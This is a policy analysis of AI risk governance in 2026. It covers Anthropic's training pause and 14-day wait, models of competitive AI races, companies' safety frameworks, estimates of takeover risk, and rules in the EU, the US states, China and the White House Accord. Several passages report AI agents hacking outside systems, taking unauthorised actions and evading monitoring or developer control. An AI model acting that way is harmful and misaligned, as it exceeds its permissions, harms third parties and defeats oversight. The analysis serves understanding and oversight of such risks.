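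Anthropic is using the time to improve the model's alignment, which addresses accident risk, and to protect its weights better against theft, which is mainly a defence against misuse. Amodei said he could extend the delay if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

He announced several other restrictions at the same time:

| Restriction | Main risk it addresses |
|---|---|
| No general release of new frontier models until filters against misuse improve | Misuse |
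| Limited internal use of one frontier model during further testing | Accident |
| A 14-day wait, as an experiment, before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | Accident, by slowing the use of AI to build stronger AI |

News reports sometimes confused these measures. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's release, but Amodei's essay applies them to pretraining. The halt to general releases has no fixed length. The limit on internal use probably does the most to prevent an accident with an existing model, because it restricts what the model can access while staff improve their monitoring.

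*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the top American developers are usually within a few months of each other, and Chinese models seldom trail them by more than 6–12 months. If a six-week delay in training put its next model back by the same amount, a company with a three-month lead would lose half its lead.

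Amodei had earlier put the chance of AI going very badly at 25%, but he didn't say he based the six weeks on that figure, or how much the delay should reduce the risk. If safety work removed 5% of the remaining risk each month, as in one of the earlier examples, six weeks would remove about 7% of it, lowering a 10% risk to about 9.3%. At 30% a month, the 10% risk would fall to about 5.9%. Anthropic's commitment to extend the delay if progress is poor makes sense because nobody knows the real rate in advance.

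Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the delay changed Anthropic's plans. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. No evidence supports the suspicion, but the company could answer it by letting an outside evaluator check its original schedule and its use of computing power.

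### Why the two-week wait could matter more

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. It also estimated that if a company kept up a 14-day wait while AI increasingly took over its research, this would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

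Each day of the pretraining delay therefore delays the company's progress by only one or two hours, while each day of the recurring wait delays it by one or two days. The main reason is that research continues during the pretraining delay. Staff can look for better training methods, run small experiments and improve existing models through reinforcement learning. When pretraining starts in January, it can use what they have learned, so the company recovers most of the lost time.

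The 14-day wait slows research itself, because the company can't immediately use its newest model to help build a stronger one, and the wait applies again to each new model. As a made-up example, suppose each model lets a company do research 50% faster than the one before. During the wait, the company does 14 days of research with the old model that would have taken about 9.3 days with the new one, so it loses about 4.7 days. It would lose 14 days over three models in a row and 28 over six.

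These results depend on the wait covering the improvements that matter. Lifland assumed that the longer wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, applied to every incremental improvement in a model, an assumption he called generous. If Anthropic waits only before using major new models, its staff could use many smaller improvements immediately, which would weaken the effect. A two-week trial that the company drops after one model would also have little effect. Lifland thinks the modelling slightly understates the effect of the pretraining delay, but the error would have to be very large to reverse the comparison.

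Amodei's "very substantial" refers to the competitive harm from starting a major training run late, while Lifland's estimate of "2 to 3 days" concerns when dangerous capabilities will arrive. The two claims are still in some tension, because if Anthropic recovers most of the lost progress by improving its methods in the meantime, its technical lead should shrink by less than six weeks. The commercial loss could be larger, because customers choose between finished products.

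A delay can reduce risk without postponing dangerous capabilities much, if the company uses the time well. Six weeks of better security and alignment work might be very valuable even if powerful AI arrived only three days later. The modelling measures how much later powerful AI arrives, but not how much safer Anthropic's next model becomes. The 14-day wait regularly gives staff time to study a new model before it influences its successors, but its benefit also depends on whether they use that time.

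### Models held back for other reasons

A company may withhold a model for reasons that have little to do with accidents. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, mainly because others might misuse it. This was a sensible precaution, but it did nothing to limit accidents inside Anthropic.

It is less clear whether Anthropic held back its unreleased Model 2 because of accident risk. Axios reported in August that the company saw rising risks and had no plan to release the model. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains and never intends to release. This explanation is plausible, and the company hadn't announced a launch and then cancelled it.

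Even if Anthropic did have safety concerns about Model 2, keeping it private would have been a weak precaution, because employees were using it heavily in their own work, which is where Anthropic worries most about sabotage. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is much better evidence of caution, because the company had planned to launch the model and dropped the plan after seeing specific test results.

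### What prompted the decisions

In four of the five cases, developers acted after they saw a model misbehave. The breaches and unauthorised actions led to the three training pauses, and poor safety test results ended plans for GPT-6.1 Astra. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the Hugging Face breach had started a broader change in how AI companies thought about developing stronger models safely. Dan Shipper, who runs the technology company Every, said researchers were worried because the problem seemed older and more widespread than they had first thought.

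Forecasts played a smaller part in these decisions. OpenAI tightened its controls in August partly because it couldn't rule out that Astra had Critical hacking abilities, which it confirmed only later. Only Anthropic's November delay rested mainly on what a future model might require. Even then, the company had dealt with real incidents that summer, which probably made the danger easier to imagine and the delay easier to justify to its staff.

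The misbehaviour caused much of the public pressure, so their effects are hard to separate. After the first incidents, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to help create a way to slow development if necessary. Lawmakers also introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" in July, according to an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office. Some people in the industry credited the letter with the summer pauses. The letter can't explain OpenAI's first restrictions, which came immediately after the breach, but it may have influenced how long the pauses lasted and how openly the companies discussed them.

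A day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. It did so only after the Wall Street Journal had reported the decision, which makes it less likely that the company cancelled the model mainly for show. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after its shares began trading and 12 days after the Center for AI Safety said that Anthropic wasn't a safe company. Amodei describes the new measures as a demonstration of belief in the rules he wants lawmakers to pass, so political aims were part of the decision, but the delay was still real.

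Acting after an incident is reasonable when the incident is small and someone notices it. But OpenAI's agents had broken into other systems in May and June, weeks before the company discovered the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic learned of three hacks by its own models only when it reviewed old tests. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. With such pacing, a company would know in advance which test results or failures required it to stop. Of these cases, GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to that, because OpenAI found the problem in testing before any customer had the model.

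## How does competition change the risk a developer will accept?

Competition usually makes a developer accept more risk, because caution slows it down relative to its rivals and protects the world less if they carry on taking risks. The effect is strongest when the competitors are closely matched and each would hate to lose.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's level of safety.

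Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the hostility between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ sets how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. When µ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by dropping its precautions.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, where n is the number of teams, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

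s × e / µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If two teams are completely safe, and µ and e both equal 1, each team wins half the time and expects a value of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected value to about 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep lowering their safety until they reach 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team expects only 0.25, half of what it would get if both had stayed completely safe. Neither team gains by becoming safer alone, since a team that went back up to 0.6 would expect slightly less than 0.25.

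The formulas change when teams know more:

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), or 0 if µ ≥ en |
| Its own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − µn/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if µ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e, where Δ is the gap between the top two teams | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] if µ < e; otherwise add (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] to this |

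When capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and it takes just enough precautions that the second team gains nothing by cutting corners to overtake it. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, and doubling the lead doubles the safety level.

These are the chances of disaster for some invented values:

| Teams | Hostility (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
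|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less hostility between developers reduces the danger, which is one argument for joint projects or for sharing the winner's profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the same model to study a profit-sharing pledge.

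More teams usually make the race more dangerous. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, for example, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, supports the usual result with a newer model, in which dividing the same resources among more companies shifts them toward speed.

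The strangest result is that the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Teams that learn they are nearly level have the most to gain from cutting corners. But *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models states competing over a dangerous military technology, finds that states compete less if they discover that they are far apart in capability.

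Nobody knows the real values of µ and e, so the percentages aren't forecasts. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that people behave as the model predicts. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who fell behind tended to choose the unsafe option. But the teams in the 2013 model choose their precautions only once, so the model doesn't capture how real companies constantly react to each other.

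### Competitors that can respond to each other

The conclusion about information changes when firms can react. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research, advances at a steady rate. If either firm gets ahead of it, both risk a disaster that would end all their profits.

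Suppose that a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits by 20% a year, that its rival's progress lowers them by 15%, and that safety research keeps up with half of full speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 5% a year. If both keep to the safe pace, profits grow by 2.5%. Assuming a constant risk whenever a firm is ahead of the threshold, there are three possibilities:

| Yearly risk of disaster while ahead of the safety threshold | What the firms do |
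|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | Race, because racing pays better even if the other firm would have held back |
| 2.5% to 10% | Race if they expect a race, or hold back if they expect restraint |
| Above 10% | Restraint can last, and racing at all times is no longer stable |

The first limit is the extra growth that both firms get from racing. The second is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival races (10%, half of 20%). If the risk is above this second limit, a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

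A high risk can therefore make competitors more careful, provided they recognise it. But in this example, two firms would still race at a risk of 2% a year, 200 times the limit British regulators set for a member of the public, because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. With a 10% discount rate and a 3% yearly risk, the firms in this example could sustain a safe pace only if neither could hide its progress for more than about 11 months. At a 5% yearly risk, they could do so with progress hidden for up to nearly five years. In the 2013 model, knowing a rival's capability made the race more dangerous, but here it lets each firm slow down without its rival secretly pulling ahead.

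A developer's willingness to stop also depends on whether it trusts its rivals to stop. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, use these remarks to introduce a model in which each firm suspects that its rival might never stop. If the suspicion is strong enough, even two firms that would both prefer to stop will race until disaster. Faster detection doesn't always help, because each firm may then wait for the other to stop first.

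Companies have shown more restraint than the most pessimistic of these models predict. OpenAI and Anthropic each held back training in 2026 without the other agreeing to do the same. But the known delays lasted only weeks, and may have been short enough that neither company expected to lose its position.

### If others will build it anyway

A developer can use competition to justify a risk that it would otherwise reject. The marginal-risk argument goes roughly as follows:

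1. If this company stops, its competitors will build similar systems at about the same time.
2. The world will therefore face most of the risk whatever this company does.
3. Stopping would remove only the small part of the risk that this company adds.
4. Stopping would also cost the company its revenue, its safety research and its influence over the industry.
5. The company should therefore continue, even if the total risk is too high.

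Every competitor can argue that its own withdrawal wouldn't reduce the risk. Suppose that three companies are building similar systems, and that the chance of catastrophe is 20% whether one, two or all three of them continue. Each company would be right about its own withdrawal, but if all three withdrew, the risk would fall to zero. The argument can therefore be correct for each company even when the resulting risk is intolerable for everyone, including the companies.

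The second step is also less convincing for accidents than for misuse. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one capable model, so removing one of three may change little. But an accident can begin separately inside each company. If each of three companies independently has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 27%. If one stops, the total falls to 19%, a substantial reduction of about eight percentage points. The reduction would be smaller if the companies' models shared the same flaws, since the same accident might then happen at another company.

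Competitors may also slow down if the leader stops. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reports that Anthropic accused Chinese companies of catching up by distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If that is how they are catching up, a pause by the leader would slow them too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a company or country that speeds up may create the competition it uses to justify speeding up.

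The best argument for continuing to develop AI is Anthropic's, that the world may be less safe if careful developers stop and careless ones continue. The argument depends on the company being safer than its competitors, and every company has an interest in believing that it is.

Competition also gives the most optimistic developer too much influence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) connects AI to the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious participant determines the outcome. Suppose a project is too dangerous and ten developers assess it independently, each with a 10% chance of wrongly concluding it is safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 65%.

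### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Anthropic's policy has allowed for competition from the start, although the exception was once very narrow, according to GovAI's account of the successive versions. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe. From the second version, it could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, and it promised in that case to press the American government to act.

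When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, it reversed the starting point. Before, it began with strict safeguards and could relax them if others didn't match them. Now it begins with weaker commitments and adds to them in three situations, set out in an appendix to its policy:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
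| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

A model is "highly capable" here if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic says it has met this threshold, so the first half of the first condition may now apply. The second half probably doesn't, because Anthropic would need clear evidence that companies such as OpenAI are not close behind.

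The appendix doesn't cover the most worrying case, in which Anthropic has three close competitors and one of them is reckless. Neither promise to delay applies then, because Anthropic lacks both a clear lead and evidence that every competitor is careful. Anthropic could still choose to pause, but it would be relying on its own judgement when commercial pressure is greatest.

The policy makes it harder for Anthropic to use the marginal-risk argument without putting its reasoning on record. If Anthropic considers the industry's total risk high and relies partly on this argument to go ahead, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also explain the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role, Anthropic also needs approval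 from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. However, these rules set no level of total risk at which the argument stops being acceptable.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that this exception drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it.

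The promise to stay more protective than a competitor offers little protection if that competitor has almost no safeguards. The requirement not to increase the overall risk is stricter, but it invites the marginal-risk argument that a second dangerous system adds little risk once the first is public. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, so the exception may change.

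GovAI thinks such clauses give a company an incentive to argue that its own contribution to risk is small even when it isn't. It also points out that if competition keeps a company from being more careful, the company should push harder for regulation that binds everyone.

### A lead as time for safety

A developer with a lead can delay a release to do safety work without falling behind. If it is six months ahead and delays its next model by four months, it is still two months ahead. If safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each month, a 10% risk of catastrophe would fall to 8.6% after a three-month delay and 6.3% after nine months. If it removes 30% each month, the risk would fall to 3.4% after three months and 0.4% after nine.

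Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, sorted possible futures by how much time people would be willing to spend in this way. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), he gave a rough estimate of the chance of an AI takeover in each:

| Plan | Political will | Time for safety | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A strong international agreement mostly ends the race | Around ten years | About 7% |
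| B | The American government makes a lead for its companies a top priority | 1–3 years | About 13% |
| C | The leading company will spend much of its lead on safety | A lead of 2–9 months | About 20% |
| D | The leading company won't, but 10–30 of its staff take the danger seriously | Very little | About 45% |

The largest drop in risk, from 45% to 20%, comes from a company's willingness to use the lead it already has. Years of extra time under Plans A and B reduce the risk by another 13 points. These are one researcher's judgements, but they suggest that a lead does little to reduce risk if the company treats it only as a commercial advantage, and that a responsible company acting alone can't bring the risk close to the limits in other industries. *Ten people on the inside* also doubts that developers will hold themselves to a standard that would make the overall risk minimal, because competitive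 pressure probably makes such caution unworkable.

In 2026, developers' leads over their competitors were at or below the short end of Greenblatt's range. Parekh (2026) scored the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI as equal in *AI*, a newsletter comparison from late November. This fits Amodei's view that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Chinese models were not far behind American ones in 2026. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's models a commercial success. In December, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best Chinese model with published weights about three months behind the best public American ones. In October, the research group Epoch AI had estimated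 a gap of six to seven months in hacking skills.

These figures mostly compare publicly available models. The gap between companies' best internal models could be longer or shorter, and it matters more for accidents during development.

How long a developer can delay without falling behind depends on its lead over the nearest competitor that won't slow down. If Anthropic and OpenAI are level and both are willing to wait, they can both delay by as much as their lead over the next company. If only one is willing, it can hardly delay at all. Even with a three-month lead, if safety work reduces the risk by 5% a month, using the whole lead would remove only about a seventh of the risk.

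### The race to the top

Amodei argues that competition can also make the industry safer through a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and competitors copy it to attract staff, customers or good publicity. He doesn't use the term to mean building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Competitors can also use the safety techniques the company publishes, and its public risk analyses help outsiders supervise the industry.

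There is some evidence that developers copy each other's safety practices. According to GovAI, 11 other companies adopted safety frameworks like Anthropic's after it published the first in 2023, and these frameworks became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But a document is much easier for companies to copy than a long delay, and they can also copy Anthropic's decision to withdraw its promise to pause.

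Amodei also acknowledges that although the strategy works best for the leading company, staying in the lead speeds up the field. Critics, including the Center for AI Safety in its November statement, think Anthropic has become one of the main participants in the race it warns about. Even Anthropic's warnings could speed up the race. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a company whose report of a dangerous capability also reveals how far its research has advanced, which can lead a competitor to hurry.

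The 2013 model gives a rough idea of how much a careful new company would have to improve safety to offset the risk it adds by joining the race. With two teams, µ and e equal to 1, and nobody's capability known, the chance of disaster is 50%. A third team raises it to 67%. If the third team also publishes techniques that halve the speed lost for each unit of safety, the effect is the same as doubling µ, and the risk falls to 33%. Reducing the speed lost by a third would bring the risk back to 50%. Such techniques are the most convincing part of Amodei's case, because competitors have a reason to adopt them even if they care only about winning. Nobody has measured whether Anthropic's contribution has been large enough to outweigh the speed it has added to the race.

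## How do governments decide what risk to allow?

Governments mostly let developers decide how much risk is too much. They ask or require each company to set a limit, publish it and keep to it, and only some governments can overrule the company afterward. This matters because developers compete with each other. A government can bind every company in its territory at once, so a developer that has to wait needn't fall behind the others.

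| Regime | Who judges the risk | What the government can do if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | The company | Nothing |
| European Union | The company, then the European Commission | Demand safeguards or take the model off the European market |
| California and New York | The company | Fine it for breaking its own policy or misleading the public, but not block a release |
| White House Accord, 2026 | The company, with an outside auditor | Nothing by law |
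| China, for public chatbots | The company, then a regulator | Refuse to register the service |

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. According to the UK government, which hosted the summit with South Korea, each framework would specify when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced it. If safeguards couldn't keep the risk below that point, the company wouldn't develop or deploy the model.

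Each company chooses the threshold at which the promise applies. The law firm Freshfields also read the promise as covering risks that the company itself deemed intolerable. Governments would give their views "as appropriate". A company could therefore keep its promise while accepting almost any risk, by setting its threshold high enough.

Governments had planned to set some of the limits on risk themselves. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that 27 nations would develop shared risk thresholds, including for when a model's abilities could pose severe risks without safeguards. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no such thresholds.

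### Acceptable risk in the European Union

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can meet the duty by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must satisfy the Act another way.

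Every signatory must assess the risk of losing control of a model, along with the risks of cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, the company has to:

1. define measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model hasn't reached;
2. test the model and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, in numbers or in words;
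3. compare the results with its tiers, leaving a safety margin;
4. go ahead only if it finds both the individual risk and the overall risk acceptable.

The safety margin has to allow for tests that underestimate a model, abilities that improve after the assessment, and safeguards that someone gets around. Suppose a company's highest acceptable tier has a hypothetical limit of 10% for how often a model can evade monitoring. In tests, a new model succeeds in 6% of attempts. If the company knows that earlier tests showed only about half of its models' true success rate, the real figure may be 12%, and the company should treat the model as exceeding the limit.

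If a risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the company has to add safeguards, restrict the model, withhold it or recall it, and then assess it again. The rule covers development and use as well as sale, so it could stop a training run. This is stricter than Anthropic's current policy, under which a pause is usually optional. Under the code, though, the company itself defines "acceptable" and has to justify its definition to the Commission's AI Office.

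The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require safeguards. It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with annual revenue of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

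Under the EU AI Act, a European regulator can reject a company's judgement of what risk is acceptable, which no regulator could do under the Seoul commitments. But it would usually do so only after a model's launch, because developers don't need its approval beforehand. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A recall from the European market wouldn't stop an American company from using the same model in its own laboratories.

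### The American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
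- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The second and third can easily be accidents. The threshold is also far below the million deaths that Saeri and colleagues used in their survey of experts.

The law sets no maximum probability for such an incident. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework explaining its own thresholds and safeguards and how it uses them to decide whether to release a model. The framework must also cover internal use, including the danger that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer sends the state summaries of its assessments of that danger, normally every three months. Covering internal use is one of the law's best features, because a model can also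 cause an accident without being publicly released.

New York nearly set a real limit. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited large developers from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with critical harm defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and the amendments removed the prohibition. The amended law uses California's definition of catastrophe and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

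A ban on unreasonable risk would still have depended on someone's estimate of the risk. To enforce it, the state would have had to persuade a court that the chance of a catastrophe was too high, and the company would have brought experts to argue that it wasn't. But a company couldn't have escaped the ban by writing a weak policy. Under the laws that passed, a company can be penalized for breaking its own framework or misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but a framework that promises little is easy to follow. California's fines are also small, at most $1 million per violation.

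According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors can discover that a monitoring system is switched off or that staff skipped a test. Anthropic's inactive filters against biological weapons show why such checks are useful. But an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its policy can't correct a policy that accepts too much risk.

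### The White House Accord

The federal government has asked companies to supervise themselves. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI) with the heads or representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

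1. Staff monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and oversees the repairs.

The accord had no dates at first. On 3 December, officials from a federal task force agreed deadlines with the companies. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the task force, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. By 31 December, each company has to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it has to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The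 White House said only that companies "will aim to have" the board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company could meet every December deadline by signing a contract, setting up a team and publishing a plan. None of these steps requires it to state how much risk it accepts, or to stop if an auditor thinks the risk is too high.

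*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". On the day of the signing, the New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team alone wouldn't have solved that problem, because OpenAI's staff had already given the warnings. An auditor who reported to independent directors might have had a better chance. Amodei called the accord only "a start", and the accord mentions that laws might follow.

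### What government evaluators can do

The UK AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation rely on agreements with developers, and neither can veto a release. They can report a flaw and hope the company fixes it, as OpenAI did with the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. A company can also refuse them access to a model, as Anthropic did to the UK institute with Mythos 5.1. British ministers have considered requiring tests before release, but these would mainly produce better information unless they came with a power to block or delay releases.

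Outsiders know little about how the American government reviews new AI models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework for these reviews, but the administration kept the framework confidential. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it. Keeping some test questions secret makes sense because a model could learn them in training, but the public needs to know the standard for passing to tell whether officials approved a model as safe, accepted a known danger or only looked at its military uses.

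These evaluators still matter because they give governments a risk estimate that doesn't come from the developer. The European Commission needs such evidence before it can order safeguards, and any American agency that gained the power to block a model would need it too.

### Registration in China

China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI already require a form of approval before launch, though for different risks. A provider whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The measures also commit the state to giving development and security equal weight.

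The technical standard behind the assessment sets numerical limits. Testers ask a model at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from a larger bank, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it shouldn't answer. The standard's 31 risks include discrimination, breaches of privacy and content that violates "core socialist values". A 10% failure rate may be tolerable for these risks, but it would be far too high for sabotage.

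China's official guidance, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, includes the danger that AI systems escape human control. A national standards committee released it in September 2025. The framework proposes to grade risks by how a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is deployed, but it isn't binding and doesn't state a maximum probability of catastrophe. The 2023 measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a Chinese company can need permission to launch a chatbot but not to use a more dangerous model in its own research.

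### Giving a government the power to say no

In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published competing proposals for federal rules. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a central difference between them was the power to block a deployment. OpenAI's plan didn't give evaluators this power. Anthropic wanted a testing regime like the one for aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reserved this power for models that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm, and warned against giving regulators overly broad control.

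Amodei went further on 30 November, with five principles for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A new assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally |
| Testing and auditing | Compulsory tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with roughly the same access as employees |
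| Speed limit | A wait before a much stronger model can help build its successors |
| Pacing | No training or deployment past certain levels of ability without matching gains in safety and security |

The government could stop internal training and use, as well as public releases, if they posed an "unacceptable risk to the public". This is a large change from the June proposal, which concerned deployment, and it is much better suited to accident risk. Parekh says the embedded evaluators would resemble bank supervisors. They could see whether a company's safeguards worked as described, so the government wouldn't have to rely on the company's written account.

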